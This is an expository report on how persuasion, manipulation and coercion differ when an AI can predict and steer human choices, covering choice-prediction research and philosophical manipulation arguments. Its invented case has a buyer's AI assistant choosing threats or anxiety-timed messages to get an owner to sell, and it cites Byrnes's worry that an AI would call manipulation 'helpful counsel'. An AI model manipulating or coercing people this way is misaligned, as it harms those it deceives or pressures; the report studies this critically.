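# Coercion and Voluntariness When Human Choices Can Be Predicted and Steered

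## Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and the problem of a predictable chooser

Persuasion, manipulation and coercion are ways of getting another person to do something, and ethics and law treat them very differently. A patient who agrees to an operation because her doctor explained the reasons for it has chosen voluntarily, and the choice counts as her own for purposes such as consent and responsibility. If she agrees because the doctor threatened her, her choice is not voluntary, or at least not in a way that would permit the operation. If she agrees because the doctor played on her fears, most people would doubt that her choice was voluntary.

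People drew the lines between persuasion, manipulation and coercion for influencers who can only guess what others are thinking. An agent with a detailed model of how a particular person decides, such as an advanced AI system might have, could predict how each possible remark would affect the person's choice. It could then make the remark with the greatest effect, whether that was an explanation, an appeal to fear or a threat. It is not obvious that the old lines still mark any real difference when an agent chooses its remarks this way.

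### The three kinds

The philosopher Patrick Todd starts his encyclopedia article on the subject with a woman called Valerie and two people who want her money. Rick, in Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, works for a charity and points out what he takes to be her moral reasons for helping people in need. That is persuasion: influence that works by giving a person reasons they can examine and reject. Valerie can ask where the money goes, decide that Rick is wrong and keep her purse shut. Cody tells her "your money or your life". That is coercion: getting someone to act by threatening to make refusal worse for them than it should or would otherwise be. (The words "should or would" cover a long dispute about the baseline, the situation with which one compares a proposal before calling it a threat.)

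Cody could also grab the purse. Many writers call that coercion too, but Kiener's *Coercion* separates physical force from threats. Force moves a person's body without her having to do anything, while a threat changes her situation so that she does the thing herself to avoid a harm. Valerie makes a choice we can argue about only when Cody threatens her, so "coercion" below means coercion by threat.

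A colleague manipulates Valerie if he sighs that, after everything he has done for her, he had hoped she would at least sponsor his charity run. He offers no real reason and makes no threat. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and works by getting a person to decide badly or by playing on a weakness, though its exact definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics, including the guilt trip, that Irving might use on Tonya when he has failed to convince her with reasons but does not want to resort to force. He might also nag her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). Some of these tactics deceive Tonya, while others pressure her openly.

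### What hangs on the difference

Coercion matters mostly because it affects whether a person's agreement permits what follows and whether she is to blame for what she did. Kiener explains that coerced consent to sex or to a medical procedure is invalid, and that someone who damages another person's property under coercion is normally blameless, or at least less to blame.

A threat that is serious enough for one purpose may be too weak for another. Kiener's example is a threat to break someone's window. Making the threat can itself be a wrongful interference, but it will not excuse the victim if he kills somebody to save the window. It may not invalidate his consent to a contract either, since he may have other ways out or could claim compensation afterwards. A choice can therefore be voluntary for one purpose and not for another, so the question "was it voluntary?" is often incomplete without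 a stated purpose.

An older use of "voluntary" also causes confusion. Hobbes held that covenants extorted by fear are valid, and Aquinas thought that a man who acts to avoid violence still acts voluntarily, unlike a man who is dragged along; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* covers both. They were right that a threatened person can still reason and choose. Valerie reasons soundly when she gives Cody her money to save her life, but nobody would call the money a gift. Here, "voluntary" concerns whether a choice can have effects such as binding the chooser or making her blameworthy, and that requires more than the ability to weigh options and choose.

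Manipulation has similar practical stakes, but there is less agreement about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, most medical ethicists accept that it undermines consent, but they agree far less on how to tell which influences are manipulative. In *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, Mandava and Millum (2013) discuss a Dr Khan, whose way of recruiting people for a study involves neither coercion nor undue inducement. They argue that if there is a problem with his method, it is that he manipulates the people he recruits.

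### Determinism, and what a predictor needs

The worry about predictable choices is related to a much older one about free will. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates their two main arguments. The first is that if only one future is possible, nobody could have done otherwise. The second is that if the conditions that guarantee an act were in place before the agent's birth, the agent is not the ultimate source of it. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully determined it. Some of them think a determined person could still have done otherwise, in the sense that matters for freedom. Others think freedom doesn't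 require the ability to do otherwise, and look instead at how the choice came about.

Determinism and predictability are easily confused, but neither implies the other. Laplace conflated them two centuries ago, when he described determinism by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and every position in the universe, and so knows the future as well as the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that a finite being inside a fully deterministic world may be unable to predict even a small system for a short time, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow. It also explains that parts of a world can be highly predictable even if the world as a whole is not deterministic.

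The second direction is the more useful one here. A predictor, in this report, is an agent with a model that gives the probability of each choice a person might make in a given situation. "She will sell with probability 70%" is a good prediction whether the remaining 30% reflects real chance in nature or only gaps in the model, so rejecting determinism doesn't solve the problem. Proving compatibilism wouldn't settle it either. Compatibilism is the view that some determined choices are free, and it leaves open whether a choice that somebody else has just arranged is one of them.

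In the free-will debate, "manipulation" has its own sense, which often causes confusion. It usually means global manipulation, in which a god, a brain surgeon or thorough indoctrination rewrites most of a person's mental states. Most people feel that the victim has lost her free will, and incompatibilists then ask how growing up in a deterministic world is any different. Irving's nagging is much smaller in scale, since it leaves nearly all of Tonya's beliefs and wishes as they were.

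Todd illustrates another difference with a case in which neuroscientists have secretly put a chip in a man's brain and use it to induce desires by remote control. They plainly manipulate him, but it would be odd to call them manipulative people. They operate him as an engineer operates a machine, whereas being manipulative in the ordinary sense requires dealing with the other person. Few philosophers have examined whether everyday manipulation does the same thing as global manipulation on a smaller scale.

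A predictor makes that question harder to avoid. It has something like the engineer's knowledge but only Irving's tools: words, timing and tone of voice. That knowledge may affect whether we call the result manipulation. Todd discusses a man at a fork in the road who gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk, so he sends people there when they ask the way to Pinsk. He deceives them, but Todd suspects we hesitate to call such cases manipulation because the trick relies on people's general tendency to trust what others tell them, not on special knowledge of the target. Wearing cologne on a date doesn't count as manipulation partly for the same reason. If Todd is right, special knowledge of the target is part of what turns influence into manipulation, and a predictor of individual choices has such knowledge by definition.

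### Mara's flat

The case that follows is an invention, and so are its numbers. Mara owns a flat and is deciding whether to sell it. The buyer has an AI assistant that handles his messages, and the assistant has a model of Mara. The building needs repairs, and a true report describes them. The model gives these chances that she will sell:

| What the assistant does | Predicted chance that Mara sells | What most people would call it |
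|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 20% | Leaving her alone |
| Sends the true repair report | 45% | Persuasion |
| Sends the same report on an evening when she is anxious | 70% | Probably manipulation |
| Threatens her | 95% | Coercion |

Steering is choosing one's own words or actions because a model predicts they will produce a particular choice in someone else. An assistant whose only goal is to get the flat would compare the four probabilities and send the message with the highest one, which is the threat. The model has only one quantity, the probability of a sale given a message, and the four rows are four settings of one variable. Each row's probability is 25 percentage points higher than that of the row above, so going from silence to an honest report raises it as much as going from bad timing to a threat. The calculation doesn't use the third column, which contains all the moral differences.

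What, if anything, makes the four settings different in kind?

One possible answer is "nothing", on the view that the three labels were always rough names for weaker and stronger influence and lasted because nobody could measure the strength. But the sale rates alone do not support this view, because they measure how often Mara sells and not why. Kiener reports that most theorists speak of coercion only when the victim complies in order to avoid the threatened harm. On this account, a man who thinks a robber's gun is fake and hands over his money out of pity has not been coerced. Suppose the threat never prevents a sale that would have happened anyway. Then 20 of every 95 sales that follow a threat would have happened if nobody had tried to influence Mara, and in those 20 it is at least unclear whether she signed because of the threat. The model gives the same 95% probability for all 95 sales,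 so its predictions do not distinguish those 20 from the rest.

The assistant's makers might also defend the third row by arguing that the report has to arrive at some hour, and Mara will be in some mood whenever it does. The assistant therefore cannot avoid affecting her, and may as well pick the hour that suits its client. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how one presents a choice, meant to steer people towards better decisions) have argued similarly. A surgeon, for example, has to describe the odds of an operation somehow, and patients seem more willing to go ahead when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die.

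The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation replies with an example. Jones is in a crowded subway car, where he is bound to bump into other passengers. One of them is his rival for a job, and Jones uses the crush to knock him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this bump. The same reasoning applies to Mara's evening. It does not prove that the timing is manipulation, but any defence of the timing has to rest on something other than the fact that every message arrives at some time.

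Shlomo Cohen's account of manipulation, in a 2025 book that the same entry discusses, also implies that the problem is the assistant's whole way of working. Cohen denies that manipulation has a strict definition. He thinks we see an influence as manipulation when we see it through the metaphor of "mechanification", the idea of operating someone as one operates a mechanism. This is only a figure of speech in Irving's case, but it comes close to a literal description of what the assistant does, and it fits the true report in the second row as well as it fits the anxious evening. Either honest persuasion becomes something worse when a good enough predictor does it, or the metaphor is too broad.

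### Options, beliefs, preferences

The assistant can change Mara's options (what will actually happen to her if she sells or refuses), her beliefs about those options, or her preferences (what she wants from a home). A threat changes her options, and a repair report changes her beliefs. Nothing in the table changes her preferences, but an assistant that talked to her every day for a year might well do so.

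Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, draws a similar line between changing a person's situation and changing her state of mind, using a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which one man does both. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him down. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. He climbs it, and the police talk him down and bring him back, advising the clinic to keep him overnight. Smith has changed the minds of the police, who now believe he is a suicide risk. The officer knows Smith's plan, but Smith has changed the officer's situation so that refusing is no longer a workable option. The word "manipulate" seems to fit both, which is one reason the line between manipulation and coercion is hard to draw.

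The discussion below covers how well anyone can predict choices and whether being caused makes all choices alike, and then the three targets in order, first options, then beliefs, then preferences. The anxious evening does not fit neatly under any of the three. Mara's options are the same as on any other day, the report contains the same true information, and by the weekend she may want just what she wanted before. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On that description, the assistant has changed the state in which Mara decides, but not her options, information or aims.

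## How accurately AI systems predict what people will choose

The assistant that deals with Mara has a probability for each thing it might do. Real systems can already produce a probability like that for any person and any question, and since 2024 researchers have been comparing these probabilities with what people actually chose. How good they are depends a great deal on what they are used for.

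### Centaur

Psychologists have long built models of one kind of choice at a time, such as how people weigh gambles. Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), is an attempt at a single model for all of them. The team took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They rewrote each participant's whole session as plain text, so a session with two slot machines lists which machine the player picked each time and how many points she won or lost. They trained Centaur to predict only the participant's choices within this text, using the instructions and everything the same person had done so far.

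To score Centaur, the team held back 10% of the participants and looked at the probability the model gave to each choice these people made. The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is that probability, so lower is better. A model that gave 70% to the option a person took scores 0.36 for that choice, and one that gave it 20% scores 1.61. Giving 50% to each of two options, as in a coin toss, scores 0.69.

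Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), against 0.56 for the older psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the person's actual choice, and the older models gave 57%. (These are geometric means, and some tasks had more than two options, so 64% is not a success rate.) Centaur beat the older models in all but one experiment. It also handled some changes it had not seen in training. When a task from the training data about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, against 0.61 for the older model.

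Much of the published criticism is about whether Centaur explains anything. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, told The New York Times (2025) that prediction here was "a red herring", and Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. This criticism is serious in psychology but matters less for this report, because a predictor only needs accurate probabilities.

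A more important criticism is that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a person's sequence of choices, such as a habit of repeating or alternating, as Xie and Zhu found in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the older models on all four tasks. If it had followed the new instruction, it would have answered J every time. When they deleted everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the older models on two of the four tasks.

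Binz and colleagues report something similar. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on smaller rewards now against larger ones later, they had Centaur predict each choice without the participant's earlier choices as input. It then did no better than the older models. Such a system would therefore be less useful for predicting what Mara will do, because she is selling a flat once and has no previous sales to base a prediction on.

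Centaur can also go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory. According to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. A model that fits the recorded experiments may therefore mislead an agent that uses it to predict behavior in situations nobody has tried yet.

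### Digital twins

Centaur's data contain almost nothing about who the participants were. A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made the idea popular. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, mostly about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's responses were over time.

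The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85% on the survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not the share of answers the twins got right. It is their accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and they now give the raw figures:

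| Way of guessing a person's survey answers | Share right |
|---|---|
| At random | 35% |
| The commonest answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Model given only age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using the interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the score from guessing the most common answer (59.3) and the person's own consistency (79.5), which is a large gain. Dividing the score of 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but that ratio makes the gain hard to judge, because guessing the most common answer gets 75% on the same measure and uses no information about the individual.

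The gain disappeared in the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions differed from the real choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins behaved too much like the calculating, self-interested people in economics textbooks, even when given a person's life story.

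Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The 164 outcomes included whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Accuracy was measured by how close the prediction was to the person's answer, so on a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.833.

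On that measure the twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers therefore added almost nothing to the average score, though they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The correlation between twins and their humans was about 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone. That is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

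Rich information helped a lot in one study and little in the other. The newer model may explain part of this difference, but the questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated the interview, but they estimate that the interviews still state the answer to about one scored question in ten and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new things. The results of the economic games also fit this explanation, since the newer model did not improve on the average there.

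### Brain scans

Neuroscientists were predicting choices from brain activity well before language models could predict them. Soon and colleagues, in *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), let people decide whether to add or subtract two numbers, and could predict the decision from a brain scan four seconds before the person was aware of making it. The accuracy was about 60%, where guessing would get 50%, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013). Most earlier experiments had used simple movements, so the scanner might only have detected a hand getting ready to move. Koenig-Robert and Pearson later reported predicting what people would choose to imagine 11 seconds in advance, as described in MindBlog's *MRI can detect the content of decisions* (2019).

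These results concern choices where people had no reason to prefer either option. Ordinary decisions are often easier to predict, even without a scanner. Anyone who knows that Mara has a 20% chance of selling if left alone can predict that she won't sell and expect to be right 80% of the time. But that forecast doesn't help the buyer, who wants to know what would change her mind.

### Predicting a choice and predicting the effect of a message

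Most of the scores above concern P(choice | situation), the probability of a choice given the situation a person is in. Steering requires estimating P(choice | do(message)), the probability of the choice if someone sends the person a message. The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a condition from outside rather than observing it.

Suppose the assistant learns from 200 earlier owners, some of whom asked for the repair report (the numbers are again invented). Half of the 200 were already leaning towards selling, and those owners were more likely to ask for the report. The report had no effect on whether owners sold. With or without it, 70% of the leaning owners and 10% of the settled owners sold.

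| | Had the report | Of these, sold | No report | Of these, sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 leaning owners | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| 100 settled owners | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All 200 | 100 | 58 | 100 | 22 |

A model given only the bottom row will predict a 58% chance of a sale for owners with the report and 22% for those without. Those predictions will stay accurate as long as owners keep asking for the report for the same reasons. But 40% of owners will sell whether the assistant sends the report to everyone or to no one, so the assistant will be wrong if it concludes from the predictions that sending the report raises the chance of a sale by 36 percentage points.

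Knowing which owners were leaning would fix this mistake. But even with a model that predicts everyone's leanings correctly, the assistant may contact the wrong person if it ranks owners by how likely they are to sell. If an owner already has a 90% chance of selling, a message can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points. An owner whom the message would move from 30% to 50% is a better target, even though she ranks lower.

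Digital twins look like a way round the problem, because one can ask a twin the same question with and without the message. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets out what has to be true for this to work, following a framework by Perkowski. Let a person's real outcome be θ + Zτ plus noise, where Z is 1 if she gets the message and 0 if she doesn't, and τ is the effect of the message. The twin's answer adds a bias η for that person and a bias β₁ or β₀ that depends on whether the prompt contains the message. Subtracting the answer without the message from the answer with it cancels θ and η, and on average leaves

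τ + (β₁ − β₀).

The twin's estimate of a message's effect is right only if its error is the same with and without the message. A twin that is 30 points too high in both cases predicts the person's answers badly but gets the effect exactly right. A twin that is five points too low without the message and five points too high with it predicts the answers much better, but it estimates a true effect of 10 points as 20.

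Twins seem to make this second kind of error. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best-informed twins overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, and twins built from demographics alone overstated them by 8.2. They were much better at ranking the experiments by size of effect (a correlation of 0.92, though from only five points). In one experiment, people showed practically no effect, but the demographic twins showed a clear effect in one direction and twins built from survey answers showed one in the opposite direction. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the original Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested.

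These are all average effects. Mara either gets the report before she decides or she doesn't, so nobody can compare both outcomes to see how the report affected her. An assistant that serves thousands of buyers could send them different messages at random and count the sales, much as experiments on AI persuasion do. It would learn which message works best on average, or on average for owners like Mara, without having to see both outcomes for any one person.

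### Groups, individuals and single decisions

Predictions about groups have the best support. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using demographics. Those questions came from survey families the model had seen in training. On new questions, about 5% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with about 3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Group predictions can still be poor when the questions are unusual. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' averages were about as close to the truth as the average from asking ten people.

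The evidence on predicting individuals is mixed. A digital twin, an AI model of a particular person, can do well when a new question resembles things the person has already talked about, but a low average error doesn't show that it captures how that person differs from others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested this with personality scores and found that many models predicted nearly the same scores as they would have for anyone. Only a few combinations of model and trait did clearly better. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

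Mara's table gives four probabilities, each for how a deliberate act would affect her decision about her home. None of these studies tested a model on a decision of that kind. People's inconsistency doesn't make such a table impossible, because in two experiments Centaur beat the estimated limit on predictability by using the person's earlier choices. More conversation may not help much, since Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview and lost only about two points of accuracy on the survey. A record of how Mara had reacted to earlier messages would probably help more, and an assistant in daily contact with her would collect one through ordinary use.

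## The argument that caused and predictable choices are all alike

Suppose the table about Mara is accurate, and somebody complains that the assistant steered her into selling. The buyer could reply that her decision would have had causes whatever the assistant did, such as her upbringing, her bank balance and how she slept, and that she chose few of them. He could add that if choices with such causes are still her own, then so is her choice to sell, and if they aren't, then none of her choices were ever her own, so the assistant took nothing from her.

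Philosophers have argued about this comparison for decades, but mostly in the other direction. Incompatibilists start with victims of global manipulation and draw conclusions about ordinary people, whereas the buyer starts with ordinary people and argues that Mara is no worse off than they are.

### Professor Plum

The best-known version of the argument comes from Derk Pereboom, who thinks that nobody is ever responsible in the sense of deserving blame. In each of its four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have set for a free act. He wants to kill her and approves of wanting to. The desire is in character and is not irresistible. His thinking is also reasons-responsive, meaning that it would have produced a different choice if there had been a good enough reason for one.

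**Direct neural control.** *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reproduces the recent wording of this case. Neuroscientists can stimulate Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic. They know that this will lead him to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done. Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible.

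**Programming.** Neuroscientists create Plum but cannot control him afterwards. They have programmed him to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time, and one day this leads him to kill White. Pereboom thinks the delay makes no difference.

**Strict upbringing.** Plum's family and community, rather than neuroscientists, shape his character. Their training is so rigorous and starts so early that he has no chance to prevent it. He grows up exactly as selfish as the programmed Plum and kills White.

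**Ordinary determinism.** Plum has a normal childhood in a deterministic world. The usual mixture of causes makes him just as selfish, and he kills White.

The argument can then be set out in four steps:

1. Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button.
2. Nothing that distinguishes the button from the programming, the programming from the upbringing, or the upbringing from ordinary determinism bears on whether he is responsible.
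3. So Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case.
4. That Plum is like anybody else in a deterministic world, so if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

In Pereboom's 2001 version, the neuroscientists with the button produced Plum's every mental state from moment to moment. Kristin Demetriou objected that such a Plum is not an agent when he acts, and Pereboom changed the case. Matheson (2015), in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, thinks the change was unnecessary and weakened the argument. But the newer case is more useful here because the neuroscientists push Plum once and he then reasons for himself, which is much closer to what happens when the assistant picks the evening when Mara is anxious.

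An obvious objection is that somebody did something to Plum in every case except the ordinary one. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, without a designer. It has the same effect on Plum's brain, and Plum seems no more responsible than before. Pereboom concludes that Plum's lack of responsibility doesn't depend on other people's involvement. He thinks the best explanation for it is that Plum's act results from a deterministic process that began with factors beyond his control, which is also true of the ordinary Plum's act. Matheson points out that the machine is a fifth case and that the argument depends on it.

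Determinism probably doesn't explain the whole reaction, though. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a gentle woman whose values somebody replaces overnight with a killer's. It is then a matter of chance whether she kills one neighbour, kills the other or passes out, and she kills one of them. Many people who excuse Plum will excuse Paru too, although nothing determined her choice. If they are right, the 30% chance that Mara won't sell on her anxious evening doesn't by itself make a sale her own. Something other than determinism may then be what troubles us about manipulation, and that would count against the buyer.

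### The goddess and the zygote

Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses only one case. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out what the person who grows from a particular fertilised egg would do. She creates that egg in a woman, Mary. It develops into Ernie, who lives an ordinary life and, 30 years later, performs the act Diana wanted.

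Diana finishes her work before Ernie exists, so she never touches his brain or interferes with his upbringing. He differs from an ordinary determined person only in that somebody planned him. Any reply to Pereboom that relies on the neuroscientists having bypassed Plum's ability to think for himself therefore doesn't apply to Ernie.

Making the manipulated person more like an ordinary one leaves compatibilists fewer differences to point to, but it also makes him look more responsible. De Marco and Cyr expect many readers to think Ernie is not responsible, but Michael McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, finds the case so unconvincing that he thinks compatibilists can safely say Ernie is responsible. Mele himself is undecided about compatibilism, and according to McKenna, he does not claim to be convinced that Ernie is not responsible.

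Diana is also the purest example of a predictor in this literature. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have argued that manipulation arguments need a manipulator who can predict perfectly, and that nobody like Diana could predict perfectly even in a deterministic world. Paru's case counts against the first claim, because her manipulators could not have known which neighbour she would kill.

### The soft line

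A compatibilist who takes the soft line agrees that the manipulated Plum is not responsible, but says that Plum lacks something an ordinary determined person has. Some proposals about what is missing concern the manipulator's intentions, and others concern how the victim acquired his values.

This reply would help Mara most, because it would let her say that a steered choice differs from a merely caused one. Pereboom usually answers it by changing the story so that Plum meets whatever condition a soft-liner proposes, then asking whether Plum seems responsible. If the condition is that no other person is in control, he brings in the undesigned machine. He regards a condition that rules out both people and machines as ad hoc. Others have used the same tactic. For example, in response to the suggestion that the neuroscientists single Plum out, whereas determinism applies to everyone equally,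 Moore (2024) imagines billions of manipulators, each assigned to a different person, in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*.

Soft-liners do not have to treat every case alike, though. John Martin Fischer holds that Plum is responsible when the scientists only programmed him at the start of his life, but not when they intervene directly. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom accepts one of Fischer's complaints, that Pereboom had concentrated on whether Plum responds to reasons and neglected whether the process that responds is really Plum's.

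McKenna thinks the soft line only postpones the compatibilist's defeat, since an incompatibilist can always adjust the case again. That seems too pessimistic, because each adjustment makes the victim more like an ordinary person, and Ernie's case shows how much of the original reaction can disappear as a result. A compatibilist can excuse Plum when he is manipulated with a button and still hold Ernie responsible.

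### The hard line

Hard-liners deny the argument's starting point and hold that a manipulated agent who meets the compatibilist conditions is responsible for what he does. Harry Frankfurt puts this most bluntly, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He wrote that a manipulator may give someone a whole new character, and that the person is then responsible for what that character leads him to do. Frankfurt thought that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether they are natural forces or another person's designs.

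McKenna argues more carefully, running Pereboom's cases in reverse and starting with the ordinary Plum. An undecided reader can't assume that this Plum is not responsible, because that is the question at issue. She can say only that it isn't clear whether he is. Since Pereboom insists that there is no relevant difference between the cases, she should say the same about the Plum who is manipulated with a button. McKenna doesn't try to prove that the manipulated Plum is responsible, and he doesn't need to, because Pereboom's argument requires that Plum clearly not be responsible.

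McKenna also compares Plum with a real person, Ann, who as a small child watched a parent die slowly during the brutal early days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life is not to be wasted, and lived accordingly. She had no more control over this than Plum had over his upbringing. But she thought of it as a source of her freedom, and most people would regard her as responsible for what she did with her life.

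Pereboom replied that there are two ways of being undecided. A confirmed agnostic thinks that no further inquiry could settle the matter, and she might well remain undecided about the button case too. An open-minded inquirer is still looking for evidence, and a clear case can help her judge an unclear one. After considering Plum in the button case, she should conclude that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

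McKenna grants that the button case is evidence for Pereboom's view, and Pereboom grants that Ann's case is evidence against it, so they disagree mainly about how much weight each case deserves. McKenna gives the button case less weight because we learned to use words like "responsible" among people shaped by parents and genes, not people whose brains were controlled remotely. This is reasonable, but it also implies, though McKenna doesn't discuss it, that our judgements about Mara ought to be more reliable than our judgements about Plum, since an assistant that talks somebody into a sale is much less exotic than a team of neuroscientists.

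Moore attacks the hard line with a series of cases. In the first, a mad scientist makes Plum's arm shoot White although Plum has no wish to kill her, and hard-liners agree that Plum is not responsible. The scientist then intervenes at earlier and earlier points in the chain of causes, until he is operating on Plum's brain. Moore thinks it remains intuitive throughout that Plum is not responsible. A hard-liner can reply that somewhere in the series Plum starts to want White dead and to act for reasons he accepts, which compatibilists have always said is what matters for responsibility.

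### Byrnes on predicting people

Pereboom's cases are about blame. Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a similar argument about the concept of manipulation in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes works on the safety of a possible future AI built on the same principles as the human brain. He wanted to give such a system a motive not to manipulate people, so he needed to know what manipulation is.

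Byrnes begins with the ordinary idea of wanting. We say that something wants a result when its behavior keeps surprising us but always leads to that result, as when a person reaches for a cup in a new way each time and always ends up drinking. According to Byrnes, we also picture the wanting as having no cause of its own, so explaining what caused it feels like a loss of freedom. If I learn that a hormone from my empty stomach made me want lunch, I feel slightly like a puppet, and the feeling grows stronger the better the hormone predicts what I do.

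On this account, whether we call an act manipulated depends on where its chain of causes seems to begin. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the act back past Ahmed to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him. If we had stopped at Ahmed's will, we would have said that Ahmed simply decided to press it.

But the chain of causes never actually stops at a person's will. Ahmed's deepest desires have causes, and so do Bob's. Someone who knows little about Ahmed can overlook those causes, but someone who models him in detail cannot. Byrnes concludes that the better one can model a person, "the less coherent is the idea" that one is or isn't manipulating him. A very capable AI would come to see people much as we see a pile of rocks we are trying to balance, where we don't consider whether we are letting the rocks express themselves.

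Byrnes does not think this makes manipulation harmless. He fears that an AI told not to manipulate people would find that the instruction ruled out nothing. He points out that people who become good at changing what others want usually carry on and call it inspiration or leadership, and an AI might similarly call everything it did "helpful counsel". He also asks why the argument doesn't prove that humans can't be helpful to each other. One possible answer is that we keep using the faulty picture and it does us little harm, just as a NASA engineer can plot a course to the moon and still see the moon follow him home. But he plots the course using physics, not that impression. Byrnes expects that an AI planning its dealings with people would likewise use its accurate model of them, which does not include the notion of manipulation.

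Mara's decision has the same causes whether or not the assistant knows about them. If having causes is enough to make a choice not hers, this one was not hers before anyone built a model, and if it isn't enough, the model doesn't change that. Better modelling does let the influencer foresee the effects of what he does, which usually makes him more answerable for them, just as a driver who knows that his brakes have failed has less excuse for a crash than one who doesn't.

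Readers of Byrnes's post raised several objections, and three of them bear on the buyer's defence.

One objection is that we can define deception without mentioning free will. A commenter imagines A telling H things that are false or partly true, so that H predictably forms mistaken beliefs and acts on them in a way that suits A. This definition doesn't require H's will to be uncaused, and it fits the case of Bob and the button. Byrnes replied that single examples may not mention free will, but that it affects how we think about all of them. He added that he had only meant to leave open whether a precise definition exists. Nobody can define a sock mathematically, he said, but we can be confident that there is something to define, and he isn't confident of that for manipulation. The commenter seems right about lies, but the definition doesn't obviously cover Mara's anxious evening, when everything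 in the report is true.

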